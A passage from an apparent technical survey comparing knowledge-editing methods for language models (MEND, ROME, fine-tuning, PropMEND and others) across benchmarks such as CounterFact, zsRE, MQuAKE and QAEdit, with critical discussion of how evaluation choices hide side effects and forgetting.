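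Liu and colleagues first tested this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on RippleEdit, a dataset of edits with questions about their consequences. Many of the dataset's answers appear word for word in the edited fact, and MEND got 64.5% of those questions right. On the rest, it got 8.2%, slightly less than the unedited model's 9.2%. PropMEND got 22.4%, the same as the unedited model with the fact in its prompt. Many questions were about obscure people, so the model may have lacked the other fact needed to answer them.

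They therefore built a second dataset from well-known entities. Each text describes an invented person or company and links it to three real entities. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the US, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. A question then asks for the currency of the country where he was born. The tests separate entities and relations (such as "currency of") that appeared in the hypernetwork's training from those that didn't. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

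| Test questions | Unedited | MEND | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in training | 8.0 | 12.3 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 9.9 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| Both new | 9.1 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

PropMEND is far better than MEND on familiar material, mostly because of its outer loss. In a version that edits fewer layers, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 10.6% when Liu and colleagues replaced the implied questions in the outer loss with rewordings. It fell less, to 42.5%, when they computed the inner loss on the answer alone, and to 41.2% when they edited only the top layers.

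But the gain shrinks quickly when the entities and relations are new. The larger version has 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million and was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. It is almost perfect on familiar entities and relations but no better than the small version when both are new, possibly because the hypernetwork memorizes the facts in its training data. It could then write "dollar" into any edit that mentions the US, without the model having to retrieve that fact. The whole dataset has only 189 entities and 38 relations, so a hypernetwork twice the size of the model has ample capacity to memorize the facts about them.

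Putting the fact in the prompt works about as well for new material as for old, so the model can do the reasoning. PropMEND also does some damage to existing knowledge. For new entities, accuracy on simple questions such as "What is the currency of the US?" fell from 89.9% to 83.0%. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits and found PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

### Examples, retraining and layers

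All the trained editors need many example edits. RLEdit needs at least half of a dataset for training, so Li and colleagues couldn't test it on more than 10,000 CounterFact edits. In Gu and colleagues' tests, RLEdit trained on as many examples as it later edited. Someone with 500 corrections to make would first have to find or write far more than 500 examples, each with rewordings and unrelated questions. PropMEND also needs implied questions that cover the kinds of inference people will later want.

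A trained hypernetwork also works for only one base model, and it may succeed on one dataset but fail on another. In Gu and colleagues' tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, RLEdit reached 84.7% efficacy on zsRE but 0% on FEVER. Better settings might have prevented that failure, but finding them takes more training runs.

UltraEdit needs neither example edits nor training, but someone still has to choose which layers to change. Gu and colleagues changed two layers in Mistral and nine in GPT-J for the same zsRE edits. *HiEdit* (2026) tries to automate this choice by training one hypernetwork to pick the layers for each edit and another to produce the weight changes.

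Training on the edits themselves avoids the need for a separate set of similar examples. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network this way and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. When a prompt names an edited entity, the network replaces that entity's hidden state in one layer. The method handled 10,000 simultaneous edits on Llama 2 and Mistral. However, it needs a language model to write several training sentences about every entity. New edits also require more training, so it loses the main advantage of a hypernetwork like MEND, which can make a new edit in a single step.

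## The methods compared on the same test

Most of the results so far come from different models, datasets and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In 2022, Meng and colleagues ran the older baselines on CounterFact alongside their own editor, ROME. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J, one at a time. The common view that these baselines have high efficacy but poor generalisation or specificity comes largely from this comparison.

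The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| KN | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KE | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
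| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Meng and colleagues describe two ways an edit can fail. It can overfit, so that the model gives the new answer to the edit prompt but not to rewordings of it, or it can spill over, so that the model also gives the new answer about other subjects. They call the second failure underfitting, a confusing name because fine-tuning spills over partly because it trains for so long. In their account, FT+L overfits, FT spills over, and KE and MEND do both. They also list KN under both, but its main problem is that it seldom changes the answer.

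Subtracting specificity from 100 gives the share of prompts about other subjects on which the edited model preferred the new answer. For MEND, with a specificity of 37.9, that share is 62.1%. The next table compares this share with the share for paraphrases, where the new answer is correct.

| Method | New answer preferred on paraphrases | New answer preferred on neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.7 | 21.9 |
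| FT | 87.9 | 59.6 |
| FT+L | 48.7 | 29.7 |
| KN | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| KE | 75.4 | 69.1 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 24.6 |

A good edit has a large gap between the two columns. ROME's gap is 72 points, FT's is 28 and FT+L's is 19. KE's is only 6 and MEND's only 3, so these two editors hardly distinguish the edited subject from its neighbours.

### Where the scores come from

Fine-tuning continues until the model gives the new answer a probability of about 97%. By then the change has also spread to other prompts with overlapping inputs, both paraphrases and neighbours. The new answer leads the old one by an average of 46.6 percentage points on paraphrases and 6.2 on neighbours. Because the lead on neighbours is so small, stopping the training earlier might have kept many of their old answers, though the edit would also have failed on some paraphrases.

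FT+L can reach the target only through many small weight changes that add up on the edit prompt. They add up less on a rewording, and the bound prevents the larger changes needed to compensate. This protects the neighbours, but the edit fails on half of the paraphrases. The balance varies between models. In Meng and colleagues' tests on smaller versions of GPT-2, FT+L scored 63.0 for generalisation and 61.5 for specificity with 774 million parameters, and 68.5 and about 51 with 345 million. In the smallest model, spillover is therefore a bigger problem for FT+L than overfitting.

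Unlike the other methods, KN has low efficacy. It applies a fixed formula without checking whether the answer has changed, and it raises efficacy by only 6.5 points over the unedited model. Its specificity of 72.9 is the second highest of the six methods, after ROME's, largely because it edited so little. It still lost 5.2 points of specificity, compared with 7.8 for FT+L, which raised efficacy by 77 points.

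KE and MEND had been trained on Mitchell and colleagues' text-continuation task, which uses shortened copies of the same passage as rewordings. That task doesn't train an editor to recognise a subject in a new sentence or to distinguish it from similar subjects. With MEND, the new answer led strongly on the edit prompt, by 70.9 points, but weakly and about equally on paraphrases (12.2) and neighbours (11.6).

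ROME stores the new fact under a key computed from the subject's last token. This design fits the test very well because a paraphrase has the same subject and so a similar key, while a neighbourhood prompt has a different subject and so a different key.

On GPT-J, fine-tuning did far more damage. Generalisation was 96.6, but specificity fell from 83.0 in the unedited model to 10.3. The edited model therefore gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one on almost 90% of the neighbourhood prompts. Its text also became much more repetitive. After an edit that made Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, the model completed a sentence about where his parents came from by repeating "Frankfurt" over and over.

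The learning rate may be partly responsible, since Adam's first step on GPT-J moves each weight about ten times as far as the FT+L bound allows. This evidence is only suggestive because the two methods trained different layers, but a lower learning rate would have been worth trying.

### Pierre Curie becomes a doctor

One edit set Pierre Curie's area of work to medicine in GPT-2 XL. Curie was a physicist, and so was Robert Millikan, which makes Millikan a neighbour whose description should stay the same. The unedited model already described Millikan as an astronomer, which is slightly wrong.

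After the KE edit, the model wrote that Millikan worked in medicine and had attended medical school. After the MEND edit, it described him as an expert on the immune system. After fine-tuning, it wrote that he studied the "physical and biological aspects of the human mind". After the ROME edit, it still wrote that he worked in astronomy.

The text about Curie himself shows poor generalisation. With FT+L, the model wrote that Curie worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, but when given a prompt about the writer's favourite scientist, it still described him as the discoverer of radium. MEND's edit worked for a prompt about his expertise but not for one about his collaborators. KE's edit also made the model repeat the word "medicine" until the text was nonsense. Fine-tuning and ROME did better, with the model describing his colleagues as physicians.

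Meng and colleagues chose this example, so it can't show how often such errors happen. It does show how serious they can be. The scores can't show this because they only measure which of two answers is more likely.

### Hypernetworks trained on CounterFact

Testing KE and MEND on a task they hadn't been trained for could make the comparison unfair, so Meng and colleagues trained new versions of both on 10,000 CounterFact records, using the default settings.

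| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KE, default | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| KE, retrained | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| MEND, default | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, retrained | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |

The retrained editors generalise about as well as ROME, but they also spread the new answer to about 94% of the neighbours. Their overall scores are well below the unedited model's 30.5. For MEND, the new answer's average lead is slightly larger on neighbours (69.9 points) than on paraphrases (65.6 points).

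The way CounterFact is built probably explains much of this. Its paraphrase and neighbourhood prompts come from the same sentence templates, so "Gazi University is headquartered in" and "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" differ only in the subject. The dataset also has about 34 relations but over 20,000 subjects, so 10,000 training records would include each relation about 300 times and most subjects only once. A hypernetwork can learn to give the new answer to any question about headquarters much more easily than it can learn which vectors identify a particular university.

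Such a shortcut does very well on the part of the training loss that rewards success on reworded prompts. Only the KL penalty could discourage it, and only if the protected prompts included neighbourhood prompts. A specificity of 5.5 suggests that they did not. If so, the result reflects the choice of training prompts as much as the design of KE or MEND, and the natural next experiment would be to include neighbourhood prompts in training.

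### Why zsRE hides the damage

Meng and colleagues also made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, again one at a time. This time they included versions of KE and MEND trained on zsRE.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| FT | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| FT+L | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| KE, default | 65.5 | 61.4 | 24.9 |
| KE, trained on zsRE | 92.4 | 90.0 | 23.8 |
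| MEND, default | 75.9 | 65.3 | 24.1 |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4 | 99.3 | 24.1 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

The generalisation scores for the two kinds of fine-tuning are close to those on CounterFact, so FT+L's trouble with rewordings doesn't depend on the dataset. Specificity barely changes with any method. All the scores are within 1.7 points of each other, each with a margin of error of 0.5 points.

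One reason is that each record has a single unrelated question, drawn at random. For an edit about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, the unrelated question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike by Australian stockmen, ended. An edit could change the date the model gives for every other tank without affecting that answer.

The scoring also hides damage, because GPT-2 XL gets about three-quarters of these questions wrong and changes to wrong answers don't count. On this measure, FT lost about 4% of the model's correct answers, but on CounterFact it cut the share of neighbourhood prompts with the right preference by almost half.

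MEND looks like the best method on zsRE, with near-perfect scores and no visible side effects, but it has the lowest overall score of any method when trained in the same way on CounterFact. The edits in zsRE also use true facts, which *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) considers easier for a model to accept than CounterFact's false ones. That is partly why the paper doesn't use zsRE. The other reason is that CounterFact's prompts are sentences to complete, which suits models that haven't been trained to answer questions.

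### Was the comparison fair?

Meng and colleagues designed both ROME, the winning method, and CounterFact, the test. CounterFact measures damage to facts about other subjects with the same relation, where a method that identifies facts by their subject should do best. It has no comparable score for other facts about the same subject. ROME did poorly on those facts in tests by Pan and colleagues, leaving fewer than half of the answers unchanged.

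The baselines could also have been tuned more carefully. In their search for the best layer, Meng and colleagues allowed at most 25 training steps per edit and tested only three bounds for FT+L. They also trained one layer on one wording of each fact, with no protection for the model's answers to other prompts.

ROME learns the new answer with random text in front of the prompt, so that the edit works in different contexts, and uses a KL penalty to preserve what kind of thing the subject is. Adding random text to fine-tuning could have improved the baseline, but the random text is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because ROME without it still scored 86.1 overall, about 19 points above FT+L.

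A small human evaluation supports part of the ranking. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and FT+L, using 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they rated FT+L's text as somewhat more fluent. The two methods had almost the same automatic fluency scores.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that edits made with these baselines, run in this way, spill over into other facts or fail to generalise, but much weaker evidence that these problems are inherent to fine-tuning and hypernetworks.

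### A second comparison on GPT-J

Yao and colleagues tested the same methods in 2023 with stricter scoring. An edit counts as successful only if its target is the top answer, and specificity is the share of answers that stay unchanged. The next table shows both groups' CounterFact results for GPT-J, as efficacy / generalisation / specificity.

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
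|---|---|---|
| FT | 100.0 / 96.6 / 10.3 | 99.9 / 97.5 / 1.0 |
| KN | not tested | 1.7 / 1.4 / 58.3 |
| KE | not tested | 13.4 / 11.0 / 94.4 |
| MEND | 97.4 / 53.6 / 53.9 | 73.8 / 74.2 / 93.8 |
| ROME | 99.9 / 99.1 / 78.9 | 99.8 / 86.6 / 93.6 |

The two groups agree about fine-tuning, but their results are hardly independent, because Yao and colleagues copied the layer and other settings from Meng and colleagues. They call their baseline FT-L, although it does not bound the weight changes. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) reuses the same layers and default settings. If Meng and colleagues chose a poor learning rate, all of these papers would share the problem.

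Other results from Yao and colleagues suggest that the settings matter a lot. On zsRE, the same baseline succeeded on 54.7% of edits to GPT-J, which is strange because the method trains on the new answer until the model learns it. On T5-XL, it succeeded on 33.6% of CounterFact edits and left 72.7% of other answers unchanged. Fine-tuning thus changed too little in one model after changing nearly everything in another.

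*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) adds another fine-tuning baseline, FT-M, which uses a different training objective, so a single table row labelled "fine-tuning" can't represent all these versions.

KN fails in this test too. It made fewer than 2% of the edits to GPT-J and still changed over 40% of other answers. The implementation may be part of the problem. Yao and colleagues describe the edit both as adding scaled word embeddings and as doubling the activations of the selected units. In BERT, doubling those activations made the old answer more likely, so an edit that did this would reinforce the answer it was meant to replace.

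KE's low efficacy matches its earlier failures on large models. Its 84.3% on GPT-2 XL may overstate how well it worked there, because the new answer led the old one by only 33.9 points on average. In many of the successful edits, the new answer may not have been the model's top answer.

The studies disagree mainly about MEND. Yao and colleagues report the same specificity for MEND as for ROME, and slightly higher MEND scores on rewordings than on the edit prompts, as one might expect from an editor that trains on rewordings. They trained it on the editing datasets, as Meng and colleagues did for the version that scored 5.5 on GPT-2 XL. The choice of protected prompts during training could explain the difference. *Unveiling the Pitfalls*, for example, used CounterFact to measure specificity while training MEND. The models and scoring rules also differ, so the cause is uncertain.

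MEND's good score also dropped when Yao and colleagues put the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "Windows 98 was a product of IBM. Windows Media Center, developed by". Specificity on GPT-J fell to 33.0 for MEND and 50.4 for ROME, and was 9.5 for fine-tuning. ROME still beat the baselines, but by much less than in the original comparison.

### When the model writes its own answer

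*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison with a more realistic test, in which the edited model writes a complete answer and another language model judges whether it means the same as the target. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025), gives results for a second dataset of false facts about well-known entities from Wikidata.

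The table shows results for single edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason before it answers, with 100 edits from each dataset. Each cell gives efficacy / generalisation / specificity.

| Method | zsRE | Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3 / 3 / 15.5 | 0 / 0 / 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 / 2 / 2.0 | 2 / 1 / 0.8 |
| MEND | 36 / 42 / 10.5 | 32 / 14 / 19.9 |
| ROME | 36 / 42 / 3.0 | 30 / 18 / 6.2 |
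| Fact retrieved into the prompt | 85 / 84 / 15.5 | 72 / 67 / 23.5 |

Specificity here seems to count correct answers, since the unedited model would otherwise score 100.

None of the older methods has high efficacy in this test. Fine-tuning makes almost no successful edits and also makes the model lose nearly all its correct answers to other questions, so a single edit appears to break the model. MEND and ROME succeed on about the same share of edits, and MEND does less damage. With only 100 edits per dataset, differences of a few points mean little, but ROME's large lead on CounterFact does not appear here. MEND's 19.9 on the Wikidata facts could be a copying error, because He and colleagues report exactly the same figure for another method.

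The choice of model explains some of the low scores. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, the model's output first gave Dagobert, then cast doubt on that answer and ended with Clovis I. But He and colleagues found that on three ordinary chat models, editing also scored well below the near-perfect results in earlier papers. Both papers promote the retrieval method in the last row, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the researchers had little reason to tune the editors for the best results. Fine-tuning, MEND and ROME all scored 1% or less on every measure in the table when Ren, Song and colleagues applied the 100 zsRE edits in sequence.

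Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, also found low efficacy when GPT-2 XL had to write out its answers. On one set of questions about the edited facts, 3.8% of its answers were exactly correct with ROME, 2.3% with bounded fine-tuning and none with KN. They did not measure specificity.

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues then asked questions that were meant to follow from the edits. KN answered 6.5% exactly right, which was better than it did on the edited facts, and bounded fine-tuning scored 0.1%. They take KN's result as a sign that it generalises well, but a simpler explanation is that KN had changed very little. They generated the questions from an existing database of facts, and one example asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, which the model could have answered before any edit.

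## What single-edit scores leave out

Researchers usually measure efficacy, generalisation and specificity right after one edit, and many tests give the model part of the answer, which it wouldn't have in normal use. Users may also ask questions that depend on the new fact, make hundreds of further edits, or train the model on something else.

### Answers that the scorer helps to write

Many zsRE scores rely on teacher forcing, in which the scorer gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer before checking the next one. For example, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes an edit with the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the target answer "Horacio Coppola". Suppose each name is one token and the edited model's first word is "Walter". The scorer marks "Walter" wrong, then replaces it with "Horacio" and checks the next word. The model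 may well then produce "Coppola" and score 50%, whereas without the replacement it would continue from "Walter" and name the wrong man.

Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. The scorer checks only two tokens, so a model that would go on to name a second husband still scores 100%.

To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. In their realistic test, the prompt includes instructions, the model generates its own answer and stops on its own, and another language model grades the result. The table shows percent efficacy for single edits. FT-M is the version of fine-tuning with a different training objective.

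| Model and method | QAEdit, usual scoring | QAEdit, realistic | zsRE, usual scoring | zsRE, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 100.0 | 56.2 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 96.7 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 96.4 | 74.1 |
| Mistral, FT-M | 100.0 | 56.2 | 100.0 | 44.1 |
| Mistral, MEND | 90.3 | 54.4 | 97.7 | 71.9 |
| Mistral, ROME | 84.5 | 55.5 | 75.7 | 60.8 |

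The usual scoring misses large differences between methods. On zsRE, it gives both FT-M and MEND nearly perfect scores, but in the realistic test MEND does far worse than FT-M on Llama 2 and far better on Mistral.

Rewording the question matters much less than changing the scoring. In the realistic test on QAEdit, FT-M's score on Llama 2 falls only from 61.1% to 56.0% when the question is reworded, and MEND's falls from 33.3% to 32.8%. Overfitting to one wording is therefore not the main reason for these failures.

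The realistic test changes four things at once, so Yang and colleagues also varied them separately, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| A language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 |

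Removing teacher forcing lowers FT-M's score by 14 points and ROME's by 8. Letting generation run until the model ends it lowers both scores more, by about 22 points. Without instructions in the prompt, removing teacher forcing doesn't lower FT-M's score, but letting the model end generation lowers it from 100% to 20.2%.

Some of these failures are worse than others. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which still gives the reader the right name. In another edit, the target was "April 1st", but the model continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd", which makes the answer wrong. The usual fine-tuning loss covers only the target's tokens, so it doesn't teach the model to stop after them. Adding an end-of-answer token to the target might be a simple improvement, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

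An edit can also fail when the prompt takes a different form. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* examines zsRE edits that had succeeded on questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?" When the prompt was instead a sentence to complete, such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is", the models failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time. The machine-translated rewordings in zsRE are also questions, so they don't test whether an edit carries over to sentence completion.

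### How likely the target was before the edit

An edit is easier if the model already gives its target a high probability. Suppose a model gives Africa a probability of 0.40 and South America 0.30 as the continent of Mount Andrews. To make South America the more likely answer, the edit has to raise its logit relative to Africa's by more than ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.0001, the increase has to be more than ln(9,000), or about 9.1, which is about 32 times as large.

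A smaller change should also do less damage to other answers. Suppose a question about another mountain receives half the shift, and its old answer leads the new one by 4. If that half is 0.14, the old answer stays in place, but if it is 4.6, the new answer overtakes it. An editor tested on easy targets may therefore appear more effective and more specific than it is.

De Cao et al. and Mitchell et al. both used such easy targets on zsRE. When the improved KE in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* was used to correct the model's mistakes instead, its failure rate about doubled on the edit prompts and rose from 3.0% to about 5.5% on rewordings. Accuracy on other questions hardly changed, but this measure could have missed extra damage.

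A harder test in the same paper uses Wikidata facts about people. Each edit corrects one fact in BART, which then answers a question about another fact that does not depend on it. For example, editing an award won by the chemist Mary Good should not change the model's answer about which university she attended. The figures are percentages for single edits.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity, same person | Specificity, random facts |
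|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.1 | 68.8 | 41.5 | 58.6 |
| KE | 74.6 | 58.1 | 40.8 | 53.6 |
| Improved KE | 87.6 | 80.7 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

Every method changes more than half of the answers about the person whose fact was edited. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts would not detect this damage. Accuracy fell by only two to three points, so it would not reveal most of the damage either.

Answers that were wrong before the edit are also easier to change by accident. On zsRE, the model kept about 96% of its correct answers after an edit but only 75% of its wrong ones. One likely reason is that the model is less confident in its wrong answers, so a small shift is enough to change them.

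The right test depends on what the edit is for. QAEdit is a good test for edits that correct mistakes. Updating a fact that has changed, such as who is prime minister, may be more like a CounterFact edit, because the model could be very confident in the old answer.

### Facts that follow from the edit

If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edits with such multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine a chain of two to four facts. One set uses false facts, and the other uses real changes between 2021 and 2023. GPT-J could recall every fact in each chain before the edit.

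The next table gives percentages for GPT-J. "Chain recalled" is the share of cases in which the model correctly gives every fact in the chain when asked about each separately. The last column uses a prompt that encourages the model to reason step by step. The unedited model is scored against the original answers.

| Facts and method | Edits recalled | Chain recalled | Question answered | Answered step by step |
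|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| False facts, FT+L | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| False facts, MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| False facts, ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| Real changes, unedited | – | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Real changes, FT+L | 19.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Real changes, MEND | 99.0 | 98.5 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| Real changes, ROME | 100.0 | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

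FT+L does badly partly because so many of its edits fail, and the model can't infer the prime minister's spouse from a new fact it hasn't learned. ROME's results on real changes are more informative, since the model recalls every edit but correctly answers almost none of the questions that depend on them. Actual performance is probably worse than these scores suggest, because Zhong and colleagues count a case as correct if the model correctly answers any one of three wordings of the question.

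MQuAKE's conclusion that all the editors "fail catastrophically" is too strong for MEND on facts that have changed in the real world. When GPT-J reasons step by step, it answers 38.2% of the questions correctly after MEND's edits, compared with 46.8% before editing. If a question asks who the prime minister's wife is, for example, the model only needs to recall her name once it has written that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak. MEND may also be unusually good at the relations in this set, which are all about who holds a position. It loses its advantage with many edits, and its score falls to 4.6% when all 1,868 cases are edited at once.

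In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) test more kinds of consequence. They count only successful edits and ask only about facts the model could recall beforehand, so a failed edit or a missing fact can't explain a wrong answer. They did not test fine-tuning. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, the questions would include the following kinds. The scores are averages over all the edits to GPT-2 XL.

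| Kind of question | Example | MEND | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 |
| A fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0 | 37.9 |
| The subject described indirectly | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6 | 37.7 |
| A fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4 | 37.6 |

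MEND does better than ROME on logical consequences but much worse when the model has to combine the edit with another fact. It does very badly on the specificity test in the last row. After an edit, the model correctly answered only about a third of the questions about the edit's subject that it had answered correctly before.

The two weaknesses may have the same cause. MEND's edit about the president of Mexico also changed the model's answer about the vice president, and an edit about Prince's brother might similarly make the model give the brother's name when asked for his profession. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 XL and found that the model kept its original answer in only 27% of them. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a different wrong answer.

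Learned editors have little advantage over fine-tuning on simpler consequences of an edit either. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* measures this with a true-or-false test. For example, after an edit teaches the model that a viper is a vertebrate, the model judges whether a viper has a brain. Accuracy on these claims rose from 58.3% before any edit to 72.5% after fine-tuning, 74.5% after KE and 75.5% after the improved KE. The three edited scores are too close to separate the methods.

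More recent work does not suggest that ordinary editors have overcome the problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging kind, although MEND did better on them than on questions that combine the edit with another fact. PropMEND, which trains on implied questions, does much better than MEND, but its advantage shrinks on unfamiliar entities and relations.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines where the reasoning fails. It separates MQuAKE questions that use the edited fact first from those that use it second, and also tests each fact on its own. The order matters because, when the edited fact comes second, the question doesn't name the edited subject. For example, the model has to work out who founded Paisley Park Records before an edit about Prince can have any effect. An editor that relies on the subject's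 name in the prompt may therefore fail on these questions even if it passes every paraphrase test.

### General ability after one edit and after many

Specificity tests cover facts, but an edit can also damage the model's ability to summarise text or solve mathematics problems. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with zsRE facts, then tested the models on eight tasks, including school mathematics, dialogue, summarisation and sentiment analysis.

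KN had the most extreme result. A single edit changed less than 1% of the weights but reduced performance to nearly zero on every task. Three of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score around 50%, and a score near zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers.

This makes KN's specificity of 72.9 on CounterFact even less reassuring, because a model could often pass CounterFact's two-way comparison while being unable to write a sensible sentence. KN's fixed formula may partly explain the collapse, since Dai and colleagues chose its multipliers for BERT, where they found much smaller side effects.

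When Gu and colleagues used MEND to apply a batch of edits in a single update, performance on most tasks fell as the batch grew. They did not test fine-tuning, but *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* compares it with MEND and ROME over 1,000 CounterFact edits made one after another. The fine-tuning baseline limits the total change to one layer, because unlimited fine-tuning damaged the model immediately. After every few edits, the researchers tested GPT-J on four language tasks and checked whether it still recalled its earlier edits.

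The three methods failed in different ways:

- With bounded fine-tuning, new edits kept succeeding, but the model soon forgot the older ones and retained only a handful at any time. Its performance on the language tasks declined gradually.
- With MEND, the model lost nearly all its earlier edits almost at once, and its performance on the language tasks collapsed suddenly. New edits failed too.
- With ROME, the model forgot slowly at first. At some point between about 100 and 1,000 edits, it abruptly lost most of its earlier edits and its ability to do the tasks.

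Bounded fine-tuning would get an excellent efficacy score if each edit were tested right after it was made, even though almost none of its edits last. Anyone making a series of edits should therefore retest all of them at the end.

ROME's collapse came from single edits that the paper calls "disabling edits". On average, a disabling edit left the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did. Checking the size of each change might catch such an edit before it does harm, but it would not prevent the gradual decline that precedes the collapse.

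Gu and colleagues also blame excessive weight changes, based on an analysis of ROME. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This is almost the reverse of FT+L, which reduces the largest changes and leaves the small ones alone. With ROME and its successor MEMIT, RECT kept over 94% of the original efficacy and generalisation and preserved performance better on most tasks. Sentiment analysis remained a problem, and the researchers did not establish whether RECT works for larger numbers of edits.

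Edits made with FT-M last better than those made with bounded fine-tuning, by the usual measure. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence and tested them all at the end. Both columns for unrelated questions measure specificity.

| Model, edited with FT-M | Efficacy, usual scoring | Efficacy, realistic | Unrelated questions, usual scoring | Unrelated questions, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
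| Llama 2 | 97.3 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral | 96.0 | 45.4 | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 | 92.5 | 22.9 | 12.7 | 0.4 |

MEND scored zero on all four measures for both models it was tested on. FT-M retained far more of its edits, but in the realistic test the model lost at least four-fifths of its other answers. These runs finished training the model on one fact before starting the next. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes much of the damage to this procedure and replaces it with mini-batches.

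### Whether edits survive later training

People often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. Even if the training data is unrelated to the edited facts, training changes the weights that produce the edited answers. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited several models and then fine-tuned them, mostly on commonsense reasoning questions. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

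On zsRE, efficacy fell by an average of 38% after full fine-tuning and by 29% to 30% after LoRA or DoRA. These are relative falls, so a drop from 80% to 56% counts as 30%. They cover only MEMIT and AlphaEdit on three models, so they are not direct evidence about MEND or edits made by fine-tuning.

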